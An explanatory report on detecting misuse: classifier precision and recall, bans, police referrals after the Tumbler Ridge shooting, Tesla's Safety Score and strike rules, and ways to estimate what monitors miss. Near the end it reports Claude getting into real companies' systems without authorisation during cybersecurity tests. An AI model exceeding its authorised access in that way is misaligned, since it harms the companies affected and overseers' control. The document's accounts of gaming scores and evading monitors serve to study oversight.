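The table applies the formula to 100,000 conversations, with a recall of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 5%. The recall is for chunks and the false positive rate is for whole conversations, so the table treats a chunk and a conversation as the same unit. Using conversation-level results for both gives almost the same precision.

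| Base rate of misuse | Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 931 | 4,950 | about 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 93 | 4,995 | about 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | about 0.2% |

Good screening lowers the monitor's precision, as the clothes shop's membership cards did, because it makes misuse rarer. Suppose screening reduces misuse from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 10,000. The program is safer, since the monitor misses less than one harmful conversation instead of about seven. But the developer still gets about 5,000 false flags, and only nine correct ones. Reviewers who dismiss more than 500 false alarms for every real case may start dismissing flags too quickly.

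The false positive rate depends on the kind of work people do. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and it flagged only 0.56% of them. At that rate and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 14%. The probe flagged about 19% of the harmless conversations in a test set from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, but the set was small, so this estimate is very uncertain. Many people in a trusted access scheme for cybersecurity do honest work that involves malware and exploits. Screening may therefore raise the false positive rate while it lowers the base rate, and both changes reduce precision.

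A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer false flags. At a stricter setting, the probe wrongly flagged just under 1% of harmless conversations in the main test. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, the share of flagged conversations that were harmful would rise to about 7.6%. But the probe would miss about 20 of every 100 harmful conversations, compared with about six at the looser setting.

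### What a second look adds

Developers can keep the looser setting if they check the flagged conversations again. Alfano and colleagues note that others often pair a probe with a slower, more accurate classifier. The second check needs to cover only the flagged conversations, about 5% of the total, so it can take longer on each.

In the 1-in-1,000 row of the table, the probe produces 93 correct flags and 4,995 false ones. A second reviewer, human or automated, might confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 2% of the false ones (both rates are invented for this example). About 84 correct flags and 100 false ones would then remain, raising precision from 1.8% to about 46%. But the whole process would catch 84 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 93, because a second check can only remove flags and can't recover conversations the probe missed.

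Developers can identify misuse more reliably by combining evidence from several conversations. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a person who misuses the model in every conversation, and that a random 5% of honest users' conversations are falsely flagged. If an account's first conversation is flagged, there is a 1.8% chance that the owner is misusing the model. The chance rises to about 26% if the first two are both flagged, and to about 87% if the first three are. Looking at conversations together can also reveal a harmful project that someone has divided into harmless-looking requests.

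Both calculations are too optimistic, because they assume that each piece of evidence is independent of the last. A classifier may flag a malware analyst every day for the same legitimate reason. Ten of these flags are little more evidence of misuse than one, and a second classifier trained on similar examples may well make the same mistake. The developer learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as a client's permission for a test or a record of where the requests came from. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers to list in advance the internet addresses they will use, so a thief can't use a stolen password from just any address.

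The developer also has to account for how much a person uses the model. At a false positive rate of 5% per conversation, an honest user who has 100 conversations can expect about five flags. Banning everyone who reached five flags would remove many of the most active honest users.

These numbers help explain why developers start with mild sanctions. A flag that is right 1.8% of the time may justify making a user wait a few seconds, but it can't justify taking away a tool the user needs for work. Banning a user requires the stronger evidence that comes from human review and the account's history.

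### What a ban does and does not do

A ban immediately stops a person from using that account, but on an open service they may need only a new email address to return. In a trusted access scheme, they also lose the extra permissions they gained through screening, and returning is difficult because they would have to pass the screening again.

The threat of a ban may also deter verified professionals, who have careers to lose. This is hard to test, since the developer can't count the people who behaved well only because they feared a ban.

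A ban does not take back what the user has already obtained or stop them from using other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier removal. It used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other companies' models. OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that used several models at once. Losing one account only inconveniences such groups, and the company that banned them cannot see what they do elsewhere.

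### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

Much of the process had worked as OpenAI intended. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. The company decided the user had broken its rules and shut down the account. It also considered telling the police, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral.

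OpenAI's system for catching banned users who open new accounts failed in this case. The company discovered the attacker's second account only after the police released her name, and then reported the account to them. According to The Canadian Press (2026), the magazine Mother Jones alleges that she used the second account after the ban to discuss further violent scenarios. The magazine does not describe its sources. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence.

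By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company would treat the danger as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when journalists asked exactly when it had made the change.

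O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the commitments "cold comfort" and argued that the attack could have been prevented. We can't know what the police would have done with a referral. But a ban alone was clearly a weak response to a person who might be dangerous, because it could not stop her from attacking anyone. It could only limit what she did with ChatGPT, and it failed to do that.

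### When a developer calls the police

Eby wants a national minimum standard for reporting because he does not trust companies to choose their own thresholds. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, says proposed restrictions on access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do once it detects alarming behaviour.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. People who plan a mass shooting are far rarer than people who break a usage policy, and many others write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. Because so few users are planning an attack, even a careful process would send the police to the homes of some innocent people, which is much worse than a delayed response. Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think the police could read the conversation. Al-Sibai reported in the online magazine Futurism that OpenAI provoked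 an angry reaction over privacy when it disclosed that it might report users whom its reviewers considered an imminent threat to others.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. In one case, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the man on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked some of the context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to consider.

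OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company has not published how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without those outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 200 people were dangerous.

Reports of child sexual exploitation go through a separate channel and are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such exploitation when they become aware of it, but OpenAI largely decides when a conversation about violence is alarming enough to report.

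## Tesla's driving beta: a score to get in and strikes to stay in

Tesla used data from customers' own cars to decide who could join its Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta and who had to leave. It relied more on measurement than OpenAI, where people review an account by reading what the user typed and judging what it means. Tesla also published most of its rules, so anyone can work out what they rewarded.

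Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. FSD also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights, including on city streets. Drivers have to supervise both.

### From 1,000 testers to general release

For most of the program's first year, only about 1,000 employees and public testers had the beta, according to the news site Drive Tesla Canada. A newsletter article, *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, puts the number at about 2,000. In September 2021, Tesla added a button that let paying owners ask to join. Owners who pressed it gave Tesla their past 30 days of driving data and agreed to at least seven more days of scoring, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*.

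At first, an owner needed a perfect Safety Score of 100 to join. Loveday (2021) reported in *Tesla Safety Score* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said people with 99, 98 and so on would probably come next. By late November, owners with 98 were getting in and the program had more than 10,000 testers.

A recall gives a more exact count. On October 23, Tesla sent a faulty update to the "limited early access" population, the term used in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The update could make cars brake for no reason, and the recall covered 11,704 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla 'software communication error' prompts recall of nearly 12,000 US vehicles*.

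Sixteen months later, the beta was in 362,758 cars, about 30 times as many. Tesla recalled all of them in February 2023 because the software could misbehave at intersections and did not always follow speed limits (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). Tesla later offered free trials and changed the label from "Beta" to "Supervised". NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering 2,882,566 vehicles, which PBS described as essentially all Teslas equipped with FSD.

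US owners no longer need a score to get access. According to Tesla's US owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, they park the car, read a warning on the screen and touch "Yes".

### How the Safety Score worked

Tesla wanted to predict how many collisions a driver would have per million miles, a number it called the predicted collision frequency (PCF). It built the original formula from 6 billion miles of data from its cars. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* defines the five behaviours that count, and Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the version for miles:

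PCF = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D

Safety Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

| Letter | Behaviour | What the car measured | Highest value counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Forward collision warnings | Warnings per 1,000 miles | 101.9 |
| B | Hard braking | Percentage of braking time above 0.3g (slowing by more than 6.7 mph in one second) | 7.4 |
| T | Aggressive turning | Percentage of turning time above 0.4g | 17.1 |
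| F | Unsafe following | At 50 mph or more, the percentage of time within three seconds of the car ahead that the driver spent within one second of it | 60 |
| D | Forced disengagement | 1 if Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of a trip because the driver ignored its warnings, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Very gentle braking and turning do not count towards the percentages. The metric version of the formula uses 1.023431 instead of 1.014495 because it counts warnings per 1,000 kilometres rather than per 1,000 miles. Both versions give the same score if the warning count is in the matching unit.

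A driver with none of these events has a PCF of 0.682854, because any number raised to the power of zero is 1. The other two days in this table each have one thing wrong:

| Day | Calculation of PCF | PCF | Safety Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events | 0.682854 | 0.683 | 100.0 |
| One forced disengagement | 0.682854 × 1.317958 | 0.900 | 95.1 |
| Hard braking of one percentage point | 0.682854 × 1.127294 | 0.770 | 98.0 |

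Because the factors multiply, mistakes on the same day lower the score slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. A driver with both the forced disengagement and the hard braking would score 92.5.

Hard braking on a short trip can lower a driver's score sharply. If someone brakes for 20 seconds in a day and brakes hard for one of those seconds, that is 5% of their braking time, and the day's score drops to about 87. A driver who tailgated as much as the formula could register would lose only 1.4 points.

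Tesla averaged the daily scores over up to 30 days, giving more weight to days with more miles. It expected most drivers to score 80 or above, so 98 was a demanding threshold. But the formula predicts only 13% more collisions for a driver with 98 than for one with 100, a difference of about one collision every 11 million miles. That is a weak reason to admit one owner and turn away the other, though it makes more sense as a way to decide who goes first in a queue.

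### What the score left out

The people Tesla admitted would spend much of their time supervising software, but four of the five measurements covered how they drove without it. Tesla ignored hard braking, sharp turns, close following and collision warnings while Autopilot was on and for three seconds afterwards. Someone who brakes smoothly can still be bad at supervising, which requires noticing that the car is about to turn into the wrong lane and taking over in time.

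Forced disengagements were the only part of the score that measured how well owners supervised Autopilot, and they reflected only the most obvious failures. An owner who never turned Autopilot on could not have a forced disengagement, so they could score 100 without supervising anything. An owner who ignored the warnings could still get in once the threshold fell to 98. If they drove the same distance every day for a week, with one forced disengagement and no other events, their average score would be 99.3.

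Tesla also assigned the score to the car, so if two people shared one, the more careful driver could earn access for both. AI developers can use identity checks to establish who is applying, but an approved user can still share a password.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, objected that Tesla was using insurance companies' risk factors, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. Those factors are reasonable for pricing insurance, where the company wants to know how often a customer will crash. But a formula fitted to collisions in ordinary driving can't establish that careful drivers also supervise the system carefully, though Tesla could plausibly reply that they probably do.

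### Points for not braking

Firm braking lowered the score, so a driver could lose points by stopping for a light that had just turned yellow, but not by driving through it. Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, tried the score and warned that it might encourage dangerous driving. It cited owners on Twitter who discussed raising their scores by coasting at stop signs or speeding up through yellow lights.

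Vice reported that one driver said he was improving his score by not braking for a cyclist who crossed against a red light and by going around the block a few times before going home. Extra miles can raise the score because the formula uses the rate of collision warnings per 1,000 miles. One warning in a 30-mile day gives a score of about 90.5, while one in a 60-mile day gives about 95.8. Vice called this behavior an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

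Brooks Weisblat, a Tesla owner with a YouTube channel, filmed a drive to see what kind of driving earned a good score. According to Loveday, Weisblat lost points for how he braked, turned and followed other cars, but none for speeding, ignoring red lights or failing to signal.

Other owners disagreed with the critics. CleanTechnica's *Amplifying Anti-Tesla Conspiracy Theorists Isn’t A Good Look For Consumer Reports* (2021) complained that Consumer Reports had relied partly on a tweet from an anonymous opponent of Tesla. In CleanTechnica's *I’d Bet Tesla’s “Safety Score” Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly*, Zachary Shahan, a Model 3 owner, argued that people were taking drivers' jokes too seriously. He was leaving more space and looking further ahead to avoid braking, and he assumed that many others were doing the same. He also admitted to being "hyper focused" on never touching the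 brake pedal, and one of his colleagues had heard of somebody running a stop sign to protect their score.

The two sides describe different ways to reduce hard braking. A driver can keep a safe distance or run a yellow light, and both improve the score equally. The evidence that either was common is thin, consisting of posts, a video and one enthusiast's experience. Tesla had each applicant's data from the 30 days before they pressed the button, so it could have measured how much their braking changed. To find out whether they had become safer, it would also have needed to check how often they ran lights or crashed.

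Any improvement may also have been brief. Vice pointed out that 30 days is a very short time for a driver to be on their best behaviour, and that the insurer Progressive tracks customers for at least six months.

Tesla fixed some of these problems. In version 2.1 of the score, hard braking no longer counts if a car with a recent enough computer detects a yellow light. That version also penalises driving above 85 mph, driving late at night and driving without a seatbelt. It calculates the rate of collision warnings from manual miles only, so drivers can't lower the rate by adding miles on Autopilot. Version 2.2 no longer counts the warnings. No version deducts points for running a red light or a stop sign.

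Tesla now uses the score mainly for insurance, and the latest version strongly favors supervised driving. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, version 3.0 gives every mile on FSD a score of 100 and averages those miles with the manual ones. An owner who scores 80 when driving manually but uses FSD for 90% of their miles gets a combined score of 98. Ignoring the car's warnings until FSD switches off lowers only the manual score, which counts for a tenth of this owner's combined score.

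### From three strikes to five

Once an owner had the beta, the car checked whether they were supervising it. A sensor in the steering column detected slight resistance from the driver's hands, and a cabin camera tracked where they were looking. Tesla could penalize drivers for looking at a phone or for looking too long at the car's display.

In October 2021, Tesla began emailing warnings to testers whose cars had reported "improper usage". *Tesla Punishing Inattentive FSD Beta Testers By Taking Beta Away* (Loveday, 2021) reproduces one of the emails, which gave two grounds for the warning: at least two forced disengagements, or at least one audible warning for every 5 kilometres (about 3 miles) on Autopilot. Tesla would not warn the tester again before removing the beta.

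Tesla soon replaced this with a simpler rule built into the software. After three forced disengagements, which owners call strikes, the beta would stop working, according to Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*. The rule applied no matter which of the car's drivers had earned the strikes. In November, Tesla added a counter to the car's menu showing how many strikes remained.

Suspensions had no fixed length and lasted until Tesla reset the strikes in a software update. Crider, a writer for the Tesla news site Teslarati, reported that version 10.8.1 raised the limit to five strikes and reset everyone's count to zero. In August 2022, Musk promised another reset but gave no date.

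In December 2022, Tesla changed the penalty for five strikes to a suspension of about two weeks, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta Strikeouts Now Last 2 Weeks*. By then the software also checked for defeat devices, such as weights that owners attach to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. Some owners complained that they got strikes for devices they did not have.

Tesla relaxed the rules again as more people got the software. By spring 2024, a suspension lasted about a week, and Tesla forgave one strike for every seven days without a new one, according to release notes on the website of Tessie, an app for Tesla owners. In September 2025, Tesla cut that period to three and a half days (Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025)). Cars without a cabin camera have a limit of three strikes.

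Under the late 2021 rule, a driver who got one strike every four days would have lost the beta on the third strike, eight days after the first. In 2024 the same driver would have lasted 16 days, because each new strike restarted the seven-day clock. Under the present rule, each strike would disappear before the next one arrived, so the driver could get about 90 strikes a year for ignoring warnings until the software switched off and never be suspended.

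One argument for the shorter penalties is that an owner who loses access indefinitely because of a few lapses, or a few camera errors, has no reason to improve. A week's suspension is closer to how a developer might treat a suspicious but ambiguous request to a chatbot. But Tesla now forgives strikes so quickly that only frequent offenders reach the limit.

The later rules omit the other ground in the 2021 email, frequent warnings. A driver who repeatedly looks away but always responds before the last warning now gets no strikes.

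### What drivers learn from warnings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, found that many drivers behave almost exactly this way. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 people who had never used a partly automated car. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month while the researchers recorded what happened before, during and after the car's attention warnings.

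The group drove more than 19,300 kilometres (12,000 miles) on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings. They took about three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the steering wheel, according to CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. They averaged roughly one warning every 5 kilometres, the rate at which Tesla had threatened to remove beta testers in 2021. The comparison is inexact because the researchers may have counted gentler reminders than Tesla did, but it suggests that the old threshold would have caught many ordinary drivers.

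Many of the 14 quickly learned the timing of the reminders. They could look away, nudge the wheel when a reminder came, and look away again. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thought they had learned from the system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

Warnings can be much better at getting drivers to put their hands back on the wheel than at getting them to pay attention. In IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, Mueller called escalating reminders "very effective" at changing what drivers do, but said that better safeguards were needed to make sure the change leads to attentive driving.

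The study was small, and Autopilot then monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a second month-long study, in which people drove Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to use a phone or eat with the system on than when they drove unassisted, and some became more distracted as they got used to it. The two studies have consistent results, but neither tested Tesla's cabin camera, which should make it harder to look at a phone with one hand on the wheel.

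The evidence on lockouts is weaker. IIHS surveyed 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems in 2022. Two of the systems, Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, lock out drivers who don't pay attention. About 40% of their users said the system had at some point switched off during a drive and would not restart. Shahan had assumed this was uncommon. Yet 42% of Autopilot users and 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022).

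Lockouts had not taught everybody to supervise. But Autopilot and Super Cruise may attract more trusting drivers, or do more of the driving, and the survey doesn't show how the same people would have behaved without the threat of a lockout. To measure the effect of Tesla's strikes, someone would need to compare drivers' attention before and after a suspension, or give similar drivers different limits. Tesla has changed its limits several times, so it may already have the data for a rough comparison.

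Tesla shares some of its difficulties with other carmakers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that most of the safeguards it rated on partly automated cars from several manufacturers were not robust enough. Many cars did not properly check whether the driver was looking at the road or was ready to take control, and many others gave reminders too late or too gently.

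### What US regulators concluded

In 2022, NHTSA rejected the argument that drivers who ignore the manual are always solely responsible for what follows. It was investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles. In the crashes with video, it found that drivers should have seen the vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact, but it said that a driver's misuse of the system "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", according to Fortune (2022). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said that it is easy to keep a hand on the wheel and be "completely disengaged from driving".

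NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other companies and called Tesla an industry outlier for "mismatching a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities" (quoted in MotorBiscuit). In other words, Autopilot let drivers do a lot while checking on them too little. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, and updated the software to make drivers pay more attention. By April 2024, NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked.

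These findings were about Autopilot, but FSD used the same kind of attention checks and could drive in many more places. NHTSA's two newer investigations of FSD are mostly about the software's mistakes. One began in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, the agency escalated the other, which covers 3.2 million cars, over concerns that FSD might not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). If that concern is right, drivers most need to watch the road when visibility is poor.

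### The rules in late 2026

The US manual still sets the limit at five strikes, with a one-week suspension. A driver who ignores repeated prompts loses FSD for the rest of the trip. If they do not start steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. This protects people more directly than a suspension because it happens while the driver is still inattentive. Tesla threatens a permanent ban for using a device to fool the monitoring.

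Europe has brought back a form of screening. The Dutch vehicle regulator approved FSD in April 2026, after 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and five more EU countries had accepted its certificate by September, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. Owners there must watch a video and pass a short quiz before they can turn the software on. Unlike most of the Safety Score, the quiz is about using FSD. It is also easy to pass eventually, because owners who get a question wrong are told to take the quiz again, according to the European version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

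Some drivers evade the monitoring completely. Popa describes owners who wear sunglasses, or place a doll's head or a photograph of themselves in front of the camera. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* that covering the lens with paper can also work. Tesla's manual states that the system stays active when a driver wears sunglasses, but an active system can still fail to detect closed eyes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* states that the monitoring may fail to alert a driver who is inattentive or misusing the car.

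In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US government what it planned to do about drivers who sleep while FSD is on. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise not paying attention, 17 of them from 2026. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is running, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. Krishnamoorthi also objected to an in-car message encouraging drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD".

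Two months later, police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y whose driver had closed eyes and no hands on the wheel, and charged the driver C$490. The car's monitoring had not ended the trip before then. The videos and the Ottawa case prove that people can get past the camera, but we can't use them to estimate how many do, because drivers whom the car wakes within seconds rarely end up on film.

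## How much misuse these programs catch

AI developers can rarely work out a monitor's recall, the share of misusers it catches, because they know about the people they caught but not how many they missed.

Developers publish many figures on the misuse they catch. For example, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total doesn't show what share of offenders the company caught, and an increase next year could come from more misuse or better monitoring.

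### Estimating what a monitor misses

A developer can check for missed misuse by reading a random sample of the conversations its monitor did not flag. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a month, the monitor catches 90 harmful ones, and the developer finds no harmful ones in a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations. Misuse is so rare that the sample could easily contain none by luck. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if something never happens in n tries, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. The rate here could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed conversations a month. The monitor could therefore be catching anywhere from 23% (90 out of 390) to 100% of harmful conversations.

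To establish that recall is at least 90%, the developer would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. At a minute each, that would take one person about two and a half years. An AI reviewer would be faster, but it might miss the same misuse as the classifier.

A reader can also miss misuse that is not visible in any one conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played most of the potential partners and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that a customer was paying to talk to someone who did not exist.

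A developer can also pay testers to open accounts and attempt forbidden projects, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team catches. If the team catches 80 out of 100, its recall for projects like these is probably between 71% and 87%, though testers attempt only the kinds of misuse they can think of. This method takes far less reading than a random audit, because the developer already knows which accounts are bad. Reflection AI's 93.1% figure for its Iris Cyber Probe has a similar basis, since the company labelled the test conversations itself.

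Victims, journalists and other companies sometimes report misuse, and a developer can use their reports to estimate how much its own monitors catch. Suppose outsiders report 50 accounts in a month, and the monitors had already caught 20 of them. That suggests the monitors catch about 40% of misusing accounts, so if they caught 200 altogether, the true total is about 500. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second.

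This estimate assumes that outsiders are equally likely to notice the accounts that the monitors catch and the ones they miss. In practice, outsiders and monitors will both tend to notice a spammer who sends a million messages, and both may miss a person quietly working on something worse, so the method probably overestimates recall. Even so, a single outside report can prove that the monitors missed somebody, as when the police named the Tumbler Ridge attacker and OpenAI found her second account.

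Adding a different kind of monitor also reveals some of what the existing one misses. Anthropic matches files against known child sexual abuse material and uses a classifier to find material that nobody has catalogued. In the first half of 2026, it made 12,614 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children from matching and 2,018 from the classifier. Without the classifier, it would have made about 14% fewer reports. Neither count includes material that both methods missed.

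Finally, a developer can search its old records again. Anthropic did this in 2026, though it was looking for misconduct by its models, not its customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Claude had got into real companies' systems without authorisation. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic noticed that the search had left out some tests with internet access. One of those contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

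The original search therefore found at most 75% of the incidents, and Anthropic knows this only because it searched again. The second search found all four, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scan that catches three-quarters of such incidents would still find all four about a third of the time.

Neither Anthropic's rescan nor Reflection AI's test measured how much misuse by real customers a developer misses. A similar rescan of customers' conversations would be harder, partly because the developer has no records for customers with zero data retention agreements.

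### What OpenAI found in its first previews

In March 2022, almost two years after it opened GPT-3 to customers, OpenAI wrote that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model. It did not say how many customers it had, so we can't calculate a rate. It also asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

OpenAI had designed its detection system around the misuse it expected. Until OpenAI adapted, the system presumably caught a smaller share of unexpected misuse, such as the medical spam and racist role-play. OpenAI also took longer to deal with some cases because it had no clear policy on them.

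OpenAI also found that academic datasets often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. A classifier could score well on such a dataset and still miss a lot of customers' misuse. Similarly, if testers based planted accounts on the research literature, a program could catch those accounts and still miss a lot of real misuse.

By May 18, 2022, about six weeks after the DALL·E 2 preview began, users had created more than 3 million images. Jang reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Together, these figures imply that confirmed violations made up less than roughly 0.015% of those images, or 15 in every 100,000.

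The 30% is the monitor's precision, since it describes only the flagged images. The same published figures fit almost any level of recall:

| If recall was | Actual violations per 100,000 images | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 17 | about 2 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 10% | 150 | 135 |

The monitor's recall may not have been very high. It wrongly flagged at most about 35 out of 100,000 images, and so few false flags usually mean a strict threshold and therefore lower recall. By comparison, the Iris Cyber Probe, at its looser setting, wrongly flagged about 5,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations. But images and conversations are different, and OpenAI may have had an easier task.

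The figures cover images that users downloaded or shared, so they leave out forbidden images that users made but only viewed on screen. They also leave out requests that the text filter blocked. OpenAI was adjusting its filters and detection system during those weeks, so the rate is an average over several versions of these systems.

OpenAI had also asked the early users to report problematic images. It could have roughly estimated recall by comparing these reports with its own flags. Jang did not give the number of reports. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic images of faces and, according to the update, believed this request had been effective in limiting harm.

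### How far attackers got before detection

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish threat reports, detailed accounts of misuse they have stopped. The reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some skilled and well-funded attackers. They also describe what those attackers had done before they were caught. Most of the cases involve models on general release, whose users face less screening than members of an early access program.

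Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

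By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic did not say how long the campaign had been running, only that the attackers escaped notice for long enough to launch it. Even a one-day delay could have mattered, because in Anthropic's examples Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, and two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to the victims' networks to other teams, and banning its Claude accounts would not remove them.

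In another case, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, criminals stole one company's AI keys, the codes that let its software use an AI model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a nonprofit organisation. An identity check at sign-up could not have prevented this, because the company was a genuine customer.

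Three weeks is a long time, but some misuse continues for months. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The technique, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another. The three companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns, including these five:

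| Company | Period | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

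Anthropic looks for these networks in account data and irregular patterns of activity, and it has classifiers trained to recognise attempts to copy the model. Before it acts, it tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so that it can ban them together. This makes it harder for the organisation to carry on with its remaining accounts, but waiting may also give the campaign more time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic says Alibaba had already used the material to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

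The exchanges in the table total about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February figure. Copying may have increased, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. If it took this long to stop the Alibaba campaign, which sent over a million requests a day, a careful individual who sends ten a day could be much harder to find.

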